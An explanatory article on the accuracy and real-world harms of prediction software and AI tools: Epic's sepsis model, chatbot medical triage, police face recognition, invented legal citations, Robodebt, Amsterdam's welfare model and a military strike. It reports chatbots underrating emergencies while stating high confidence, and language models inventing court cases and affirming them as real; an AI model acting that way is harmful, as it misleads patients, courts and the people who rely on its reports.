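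Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and doctors have far less time to treat it than most breast cancers. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 per cent increase in mortality. In 2018 Epic, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a program that estimates patients' risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

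In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the program on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had found an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

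About 7 per cent of the patients had sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At those rates, the program would raise an alert for 180 of every 1,000 patients, and only about 22 of them would have sepsis. Staff would check about 158 patients without sepsis, and the program would miss about 48 of the 70 with it.

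Much of the gap between the two AUC figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which departments use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor had already recognised. Wong, Singh and colleagues removed the scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

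The program's accuracy also varied between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests found AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

### The second version

Epic released a replacement in 2022. Each hospital can train it on its own records, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

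*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on about 227,000 patient visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. With the alert threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old one.

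The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60 per cent of cases, one health system had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes some patients. The program is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. Catching 60 per cent of the other 70 per cent means catching only about 42 of every 100 sepsis cases.

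At best, 26 per cent of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, close to the 28 per cent of recalled women in the Swedish trial who had cancer. But a recall happens once, while the sepsis program recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis in the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours to reduce interruptions, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Staff who get many false alarms may also start to ignore the true ones.

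Among patients the new version correctly flagged, the typical alert came about 1.4 to 7 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, depending on the health system. This could give doctors time to start treatment sooner, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether patients were treated earlier or whether fewer died.

An alert can also affect the data that researchers use to check it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered laboratory cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct even if the patient did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this had little effect, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the new one arrived.

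### Predictions that confirm themselves

A prediction can also change what happens to the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to limit it to the patients likely to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works best on fast-growing tumours, so these patients lose a treatment that would have helped them.

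Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. If everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 of the first group and 40 of the second are alive after six months. Without radiotherapy, just as many of the first group survive, but only 20 of the second. The third row of the table shows a different policy, in which the hospital uses the same prediction to give patients with fast-growing tumours an extra treatment that works.

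| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC of the model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiotherapy for everyone | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours only | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Radiotherapy for everyone, plus extra treatment for fast-growing tumours | 70 | 60 | 0.55 |

When a model sorts patients into just two groups, its AUC is the average of two shares:

AUC = ½ × (share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours + share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing tumours)

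In the first row, these shares are 70/110 and 60/90, which gives an AUC of 0.65. In the second, they are 70/90 and 80/110, which gives 0.75, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more patients have died. In the third row, the model appears to have got worse even though 20 more patients have survived. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the helpful one.

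A calibration check would show that the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40 per cent chance of survival, and that only 20 per cent survived under the harmful policy. But the hospital might conclude that its patients had been sicker that year and update the model to predict 20 per cent. The new predictions would be accurate, and the hospital would have even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

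van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed any group's outcomes. Either the hospital treats each group as it did before, or it has changed the treatment only where that makes no difference. Perfect calibration after the change is therefore a sign that the model has had no effect.

The proofs assume that the model divides patients into two groups and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors do use some scores for small cell lung cancer in this way, to avoid giving aggressive treatment to patients who seem unlikely to benefit.

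*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another hypothetical case, involving a machine that adds oxygen to the blood when the lungs fail. If a hospital stops offering the machine to patients with less than a 10 per cent chance of survival, more of them may die. The machine might later improve enough to save many such patients, but the hospital would not find out, just as the bank that refused all seasonal workers never learned that most would have repaid.

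Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to a random selection of clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show more deaths among the patients of doctors who had the model, no matter how high its AUC.

### Members of the public using chatbots

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has to decide which symptoms to mention and whether to follow the advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of a medical problem, such as gallstones or pneumonia, and asked which conditions they suspected and which of five kinds of care they would seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used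 either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

The experiment ran from August to October 2024 and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all of which are now old. When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 per cent of the time. People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those who used one, and were more likely to name a relevant condition.

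The transcripts show where the information was lost.

| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model given the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Part of the first drop came from participants who left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of these. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

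Many participants left relevant conditions out of their answers even when a model had named them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were relevant. The conditions participants listed were correct only slightly more often than the models' suggestions.

The participants were not ill. Real patients can feel their symptoms and may answer a follow-up question better than someone working from a written description, but they may also be frightened or in a hurry. Newer models might ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher medical test scores would lead to better results with real users.

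### How urgent does a chatbot think it is?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). ChatGPT Health ran on gpt-5-mini thinking at the time and had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring the symptoms at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

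ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 52 per cent of responses to emergencies, advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It overestimated the urgency in 65 per cent of responses to cases that people could safely monitor at home, though it never advised any of these patients to go to an emergency department. A day's delay in an emergency can be fatal, whereas an unnecessary appointment wastes some time and money.

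The 52 per cent figure comes from only 64 responses about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 mistakes. When the researchers tried four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. So the test shows that the product could miss emergencies that were still developing, but not that it would miss half of all emergencies.

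Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts to see whether ChatGPT Health would display a banner with details of a crisis line. Only 4 ever triggered it. For one patient, the banner appeared for all 16 versions that described only symptoms but for none of the 16 that added normal test results, even though the patient's thoughts were the same.

The test format can change the results considerably. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single-letter answer and did not let the chatbot ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026) gave the same four emergency cases to six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

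| Question and answer format | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---:|
| Original question, one-letter answer | 17% |
| Question in a patient's words, one-letter answer | 21% |
| Question in a patient's words, free answer | 50% |

Every free answer scored as a mistake had advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring placed one level below an emergency. The format had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with a different description of an asthma attack. Three models recommended emergency care in every free answer but chose the correct lettered option at most 24 per cent of the time.

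Fraile Navarro and colleagues' results show that a figure from one format may not carry over to another. They did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not show that its 52 per cent was wrong. Same-day advice could still be dangerous for someone whose asthma is getting worse by the hour. Many of the free answers also told the patient to check something and seek more urgent care depending on the result. Such advice is safe only if the patient does the check and understands the result, and Bean and colleagues' participants often failed to use correct information from a chatbot.

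*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated high-risk cases too low in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 of 50 and Grok 4.1 in 11 of 50. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so these figures cannot show how much chatbots have improved.

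A chatbot could do less harm if it passed uncertain cases to a nurse, but it would need a reliable measure of its own uncertainty. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to state their confidence when judging the urgency of psychiatric cases. They stated high confidence in 95.6 per cent of their ratings, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency, so a rule that passed only low-confidence cases to a nurse would have missed all 23.

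### Language models used by clinicians

A doctor who consults a language model knows which symptoms matter and can examine the patient or order a test before acting. A wrong suggestion should therefore do less harm than it would to a patient using the model at home, unless the doctor trusts the suggestion too much.

However, doctors do not automatically get better results with a model. Bean and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. As in the experiment with the public, the final answers of people using the model did not fully reflect the information it could provide.

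*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examines how a product for doctors judges the urgency of cases. As the title indicates, its errors tended towards caution. Such errors are usually less dangerous, but a doctor who always followed the product's advice would send some patients to hospital unnecessarily.

Experiments on prepared cases leave out much of routine care. In a clinic, a doctor decides whether to consult the model, types a question between appointments and may see the patient again next week. A study of routine care would have to record how often the model changed the doctor's decision and what happened to the patient afterwards.

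### What each kind of study can measure

Randomised trials can measure what happens to patients, but they are slow. The Swedish trial enrolled its first participants in 2021 and published its results on interval cancers in 2026. By then, the software had a newer version, which gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers in the test on past mammograms, up from 87.1 per cent. The newer version may well do better in practice, but the trial did not test it. The trial also cannot show what would happen in a country where most mammograms already have only one reader, because it compared the software with double reading.

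Testing a system on a hospital's own patients, as Wong and colleagues did, can reveal that the developer's figures overstate its performance or that a threshold does not suit the hospital. It takes months instead of years, but it measures how well the predictions match the recorded outcomes, so a self-confirming prediction would count as accurate.

Researchers can test a chatbot on written cases within days of its release and change one detail at a time to find what causes a mistake. Such tests are good at finding specific faults, such as a crisis banner that disappears when the user mentions normal test results, but they are much less reliable for estimating how often real users will be harmed.

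A second language model cannot easily stand in for the user either. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. Their scores for naming conditions also had no relationship with people's scores, so the simulation did not show which medical problems people would find hardest. Medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how people would do. On some topics, a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 per cent of the people using it gave a correct answer.

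Bean and colleagues therefore recommend that developers test medical chatbots with a wide range of real people before releasing them. They collected 2,400 responses for their own experiment in less than eight weeks, so such a test need not delay a product for long.

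## What has happened in policing, courts, welfare and war?

A woman recalled after a mammogram has more tests before anyone operates. Police, lawyers, welfare offices and armies also act on uncertain outputs, but they do not always check them first. In some of the best-documented failures, officials treated an estimate as proof and left the person it concerned, who was sometimes in jail, to disprove it.

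### One comparison or ten million

Face recognition software measures how similar two faces look and reports a match when the similarity passes a cut-off. A phone makes one comparison, between the person holding it and its owner. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, a thief who picks up the phone has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it.

Police with a picture of an unknown suspect may compare it with every face in a database. For people other than the suspect,

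expected false matches = number of faces searched × false match rate

Searching ten million faces with the same software produces an average of ten false matches. About 1 match in 11 is right if the suspect is in the database and the software finds them, and none are right if the suspect is not in the database.

The best software does far better than this on good photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition, often ranks algorithms with the cut-off for a match set so that 3 in 1,000 searches for someone absent from the database return a false match. In a database of 12 million faces, that is roughly one false match in 4 billion comparisons. The Japanese company NEC said in 2025 that its algorithm failed to find the right person in only 0.07 per cent of searches in a NIST test with 12 million people.

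Such tests mostly use photographs of people facing the camera in good light, but a detective may have only a frame from a shop's security video. Crumpler (2020), in *How Accurate are Facial Recognition Systems – and Why Does It Matter?*, reports that one leading algorithm's error rate in NIST's tests rose from 0.1 per cent with good mugshots to 9.3 per cent with pictures taken "in the wild", where people may look away or be partly hidden. In an older NIST test with video from a sports venue, accuracy ranged from 36 to 87 per cent, depending on camera position. Newer software works better with poor images but cannot recover details the camera did not record.

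In a NIST study, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found that many face recognition algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others. The rates were often higher for Black and East Asian faces, although the differences were much smaller for some of the best algorithms.

Many police face searches set no minimum similarity score. The software lists the most similar faces, so somebody heads the list even when the suspect is not in the database. That person probably looks like the suspect, so an officer comparing the two pictures or a witness viewing a line-up may misidentify them too.

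### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In 2025 police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a woman who had used a fake identity card in a series of bank frauds. The police department of West Fargo, a separate city, had a similar case and its own face recognition software. The department ran the photo on the fake card through the software, which pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

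The Fargo police chief, Dave Zibolski, later admitted in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched for the woman in the banks' surveillance pictures. This mistake would have mattered even with perfect software, because a correct match would have identified the face on the card but not the person who carried it into the bank.

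News reports often say Lipps spent six months in jail. By the dates Zibolski gave in WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*, she spent 163 days there, or a little over five months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2025 | Police arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
| 30 October | A jail in Cass County, North Dakota, books her in |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn that she is in the jail |
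| About 12 December | Her lawyer tells them that he has evidence in her favour |
| 23 December | Prosecutors drop the charges |
| 24 December | The jail releases her |

The false lead may not account for all of this time. Lipps spent the first 108 days in Tennessee, where, according to her own complaint, authorities were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. She spent the other 55 days in North Dakota, unable to pay a bond of $100,000.

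Lipps's lawyer used ordinary bank records to show that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges less than two weeks after Fargo police heard of the evidence. A detective could have asked about her whereabouts before seeking a warrant, but Lipps had to establish them herself while in jail. According to the complaint described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she had lost her home and car by the time she got out.

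*Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reported in September that Lipps had sued the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, in federal court. She alleges that Heck asked for the warrant without a proper investigation, and that she differs from the woman in the surveillance pictures in build, facial features and tattoos. She does not accuse Heck of running the software. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

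The police chief's admissions are stronger evidence than the complaint, because they went against his department's interests. He had first told WDAY Radio that he did not believe his department had made mistakes, and that the match was not the only basis for the case. Days later he acknowledged several errors. He told reporters that he had found no malicious conduct and suggested "a lack of knowledge" or an oversight, according to KFGO (2026). He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. Prosecutors had dismissed the charges in a way that lets them refile.

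West Fargo police had the same match but charged nobody. They told MPR News that they did not have enough evidence against any person of interest in their own case. The two departments acted differently on the same output, and only Fargo's decision put Lipps in jail.

Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists the temporary rules that Fargo then introduced. Only criminal investigators may use face recognition, a commander must approve each case and track each search, and a state or federal body must run the search. The department may no longer use another police force's software. These rules should prevent more confusion like that over which picture West Fargo had searched. But none of the listed rules requires detectives to find independent evidence before they ask for a warrant.

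### The case for using matches as leads

Police forces that defend face recognition usually argue that a match should only start an investigation. The figures for the ten-million-face search support this argument. A match raises the probability that a person is the suspect from at most one in ten million to about one in 11, if the suspect is in the database. That is high enough to justify checking where the person was on the day of the crime, but far too low to justify jailing them.

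Detroit police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after facial recognition software suggested her and a carjacking victim then picked her out of a set of photographs. The police chief, James White, blamed investigative lapses and not the software, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). In a 2024 settlement of an earlier wrongful-arrest case, Detroit agreed not to arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a photo line-up that directly followed one.

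There is some evidence that facial recognition helps the police. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 from cameras that compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, though this figure does not show how many of those arrested would have been caught anyway. The cameras scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts. An officer who gets an alert can stop the person and check their identity, so a mistake may delay them by a few minutes. But eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people.

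In *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities*, Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020, as police forces adopted the technology at different times, to see whether it affected crime. Adoption was associated with lower rates of serious violence and homicide, and they found no widening of racial gaps in arrests for violent crimes. However, the cities did not adopt the technology at random, so other changes in policing could explain part of the difference. Some of the same researchers had found in 2022 that cities using facial recognition had larger racial gaps in arrests.

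Detectives may treat a match as more than a lead even when a rule forbids it. *Arrested by AI*, a *Washington Post* investigation by MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer (2025), found 15 US police departments that had arrested people after a match without independent evidence tying them to the crime. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, cites the investigation in its *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* to argue that police ignore their own standards.

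Several lawsuits describe police relying on a facial recognition match despite missing or conflicting evidence. A man named Killinger says in his complaint that the officer who arrested him later testified that a match needed corroboration and that there had been none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In Florida, police trusted a match over the alibi of a man named Dillon, who told them he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026).

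Dillon's lawyers claim that police already had evidence supporting his alibi. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026) from the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation representing him, alleges that a search of number-plate records had not placed his vehicles in the county around the time of the crime, and that the officer left this out of the warrant application. It also alleges that the officer did not tell the judge how poor the suspect's picture was. Without that information, a judge cannot know that the software's "match" came from a bad image.

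CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. This is a minimum, since a defendant may never learn that police used the software. The count also doesn't give an error rate, because nobody publishes how many searches police run or how many arrests follow.

### What judges have said about face matches

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests that rest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the case concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

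According to the complaint, the police department's own policy allowed matches to be used only as leads. The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing and argued that he was immune from the lawsuit because Osorio had not shown a breach of clearly established law. Meredith refused to grant him immunity at this stage. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio.

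The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but does not decide who wins. When considering a request to dismiss a case at this stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer relied on the match alone. Other courts do not have to follow a trial judge's ruling, although they may find its reasoning persuasive.

An Ohio trial judge barred evidence against a murder suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert, and prosecutors appealed. ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* argues that a detective hid the use of face recognition and told the judge who issued the search warrant that there had been an "identification". The appeals court reversed the trial judge's decision in September 2025 and sent the case back. If courts allow such evidence, police have less reason to tell judges about a face recognition match, and defendants have less chance to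 challenge it.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers and people who represent themselves have also cited cases in court that a language model invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 lawsuit against an airline, two New York lawyers submitted a document that cited six non-existent cases from ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000. One of the fined lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and the answer was yes, which shows that a check that uses the same model may repeat the mistake.

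Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such material. It covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented content. The database contained 509 cases in early November 2025, when Charlotin was adding a few a day. At three a day, the total would have passed 1,500 a year later. The cases come from many countries and involve both lawyers and unrepresented people. The database also records the penalties courts imposed.

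The count does not measure how often language models invent cases or how often lawyers fail to notice them. It leaves out filings with no invented cases, as well as invented cases that nobody detected or that a court did not mention. A rise in the total could mean that more people use language models, that judges check more carefully, or that users have become more careless. The total can rise even when the rate falls. If 1 per cent of 10,000 filings written with AI contain an invented case, there are 100 such filings, but if the rate halves and the number of filings rises to 100,000, there are 500.

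A false citation is easier to catch than many other errors because a judge or an opposing lawyer can search a legal database for the case name and find that no such case exists. Several people have a reason to search, and the opposing side gains if it finds a mistake. A wrongly rejected job applicant, by contrast, usually has nothing to look up that would reveal the error.

Even so, an invented case can get past a judge. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court issued a divorce order, prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that did not exist. The wife appealed, and in 2025 the appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. She got the error corrected because she could appeal and someone checked the citations, but she had to go through a second court proceeding to do it.

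Looking up real documents does not eliminate hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal research tools that search a database and then write an answer from what they find. In the first half of 2024, they put just over 200 questions to these tools and to GPT-4 without a database. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or cited a source that did not support its claim.

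| Tool | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---:|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 17% |
| Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

The figure for Ask Practical Law AI was low partly because it often did not answer, and more than 60 per cent of its replies were incomplete. Lexis+ AI had the best result, answering 65 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers chose many questions to be difficult, and some contained a false assumption, so the rates do not describe everyday legal work. The tools have also changed since 2024.

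These hallucinations are harder to catch than the ones in *Mata*. A citation may lead to a real case that doesn't support the claim, or that a later court has overruled. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented an abortion-law standard as current although the US Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. A reader who checks only that the case exists may feel reassured. To catch the mistake, someone has to read the case and check how later courts treated it, which takes much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

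### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients under a scheme known as Robodebt. Its software, which used no machine learning, compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with annual figures from the tax office. If the two disagreed and the person did not supply better evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year, or over the period an employer had reported.

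The problem was that benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight. A casual worker might stay on an employer's books all year but get no shifts from July to December, then earn A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June. The worker would correctly receive a benefit of A$500 a fortnight from July to December. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in a fortnight.

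| | July to December | January to June |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$75 | A$75 |

Based on the averaged income, the worker seems to have been overpaid A$425 in each of the first 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,525, but the real debt is zero. The error came from treating an average as evidence of what the worker earned in a particular fortnight. The software's division and the tax office's annual figure were both correct.

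Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it makes the largest mistakes for people with irregular work, who are also especially likely to move on and off benefits. The agency could have used the average safely by treating a mismatch as a reason to look at payslips or ask an employer. Staff had used averages in some earlier cases, but under Robodebt the agency largely stopped collecting employers' records itself, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

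The recipients had to do the checking. A letter asked them to explain the mismatch, often for a job they had left years before. Anyone who never saw the letter, or could not find old payslips or bank statements, could end up with a debt based on the average. The agency could add a 10 per cent penalty, send debt collectors and take the money from a tax refund. Like Lipps, they needed their own records to disprove a claim for which the authorities had little evidence.

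People could appeal, and some won, but a successful appeal could correct one person's debt and leave in place the rule that had produced it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not challenge the decision in a higher court, but it kept using averages for everyone else. Decisions at that level were not public, so other recipients could not easily learn of the ruling.

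In November 2019 the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato, from whom it had demanded about A$2,750. The Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that the average was not a sufficient basis for the demand. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

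The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million in the class action, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The refunds could not undo the years of worry. A Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry, heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

In its July 2023 report, the Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Officials and ministers went ahead without changing the law, and the Commission found that the cabinet had received misleading information. Former prime minister Scott Morrison, the responsible minister when the cabinet approved the scheme, rejected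 the findings against him.

Better software would not have prevented any of this. The government also had a financial reason not to look for the mistake, because each false debt that someone paid counted as a saving. In effect, the agency set its action threshold by counting the money it would lose by letting a real debt go and leaving out nearly all of the harm to people who owed nothing.

### Amsterdam tests a model and abandons it

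Amsterdam took more care with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) reports that the model used 15 facts about each applicant and that the city left out nationality and other sensitive characteristics. A high score would lead to an investigation by a city employee, not an automatic refusal.

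Although the model did not use nationality, in early tests it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch people, probably because other facts about an applicant partly reveal their background. The developers then gave past cases from different groups different weights in training, and the measured gap shrank.

In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than the city's employees would have, but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending about €500,000.

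So a correction that had worked on old records failed on new applicants, much as a model calibrated on one set of bank payments can be wrong about another. No test on the old records alone could have shown this. The trial exposed some applicants to needless investigations, which can be stressful for people who need money quickly. But it was limited to a few months, and a person investigated each case before deciding on it.

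Critics of the project included a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who objected to the city's errors and also doubted that it should treat applicants as possible cheats at all. A more accurate model would not have resolved the second objection. The trial still gave the city a reason to stop that both sides could accept, because the model failed by the city's own standards.

### The strike on a school in Minab

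The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), the Maven targeting system, which Palantir supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

Press reports that cite US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

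These accounts could all be true. Suppose a military database lists a building as a barracks, although it has since become a school. Software could retrieve and rank that record as its maker intended, and an officer could approve a strike because the system presented the building as a confirmed target. Both the outdated record and the officer's trust in the system would then have contributed to the deaths.

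The pace of the campaign does not prove that nobody checked the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people may review targets at once. Fifty teams sharing the work equally would have 72 minutes per target. But even a long review achieves little if the reviewers see only the record that contains the mistake. A recent satellite image, or a call to someone who knows the town, could reveal a school that the database does not show.

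In war, the people at risk usually cannot correct an error in the record. Lipps could produce bank statements and Robodebt's targets could look for payslips, but a child in a classroom does not know that the building is on a target list. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, therefore requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and, in case of doubt, to presume that a school is in civilian use.

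By 26 November 2026 the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. The public evidence does not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only processed a target that people had already chosen. It also does not establish whether Claude handled any information about the school, how old that information was, or who received the warnings that officials say were ignored.

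## Does a human check prevent the harm?

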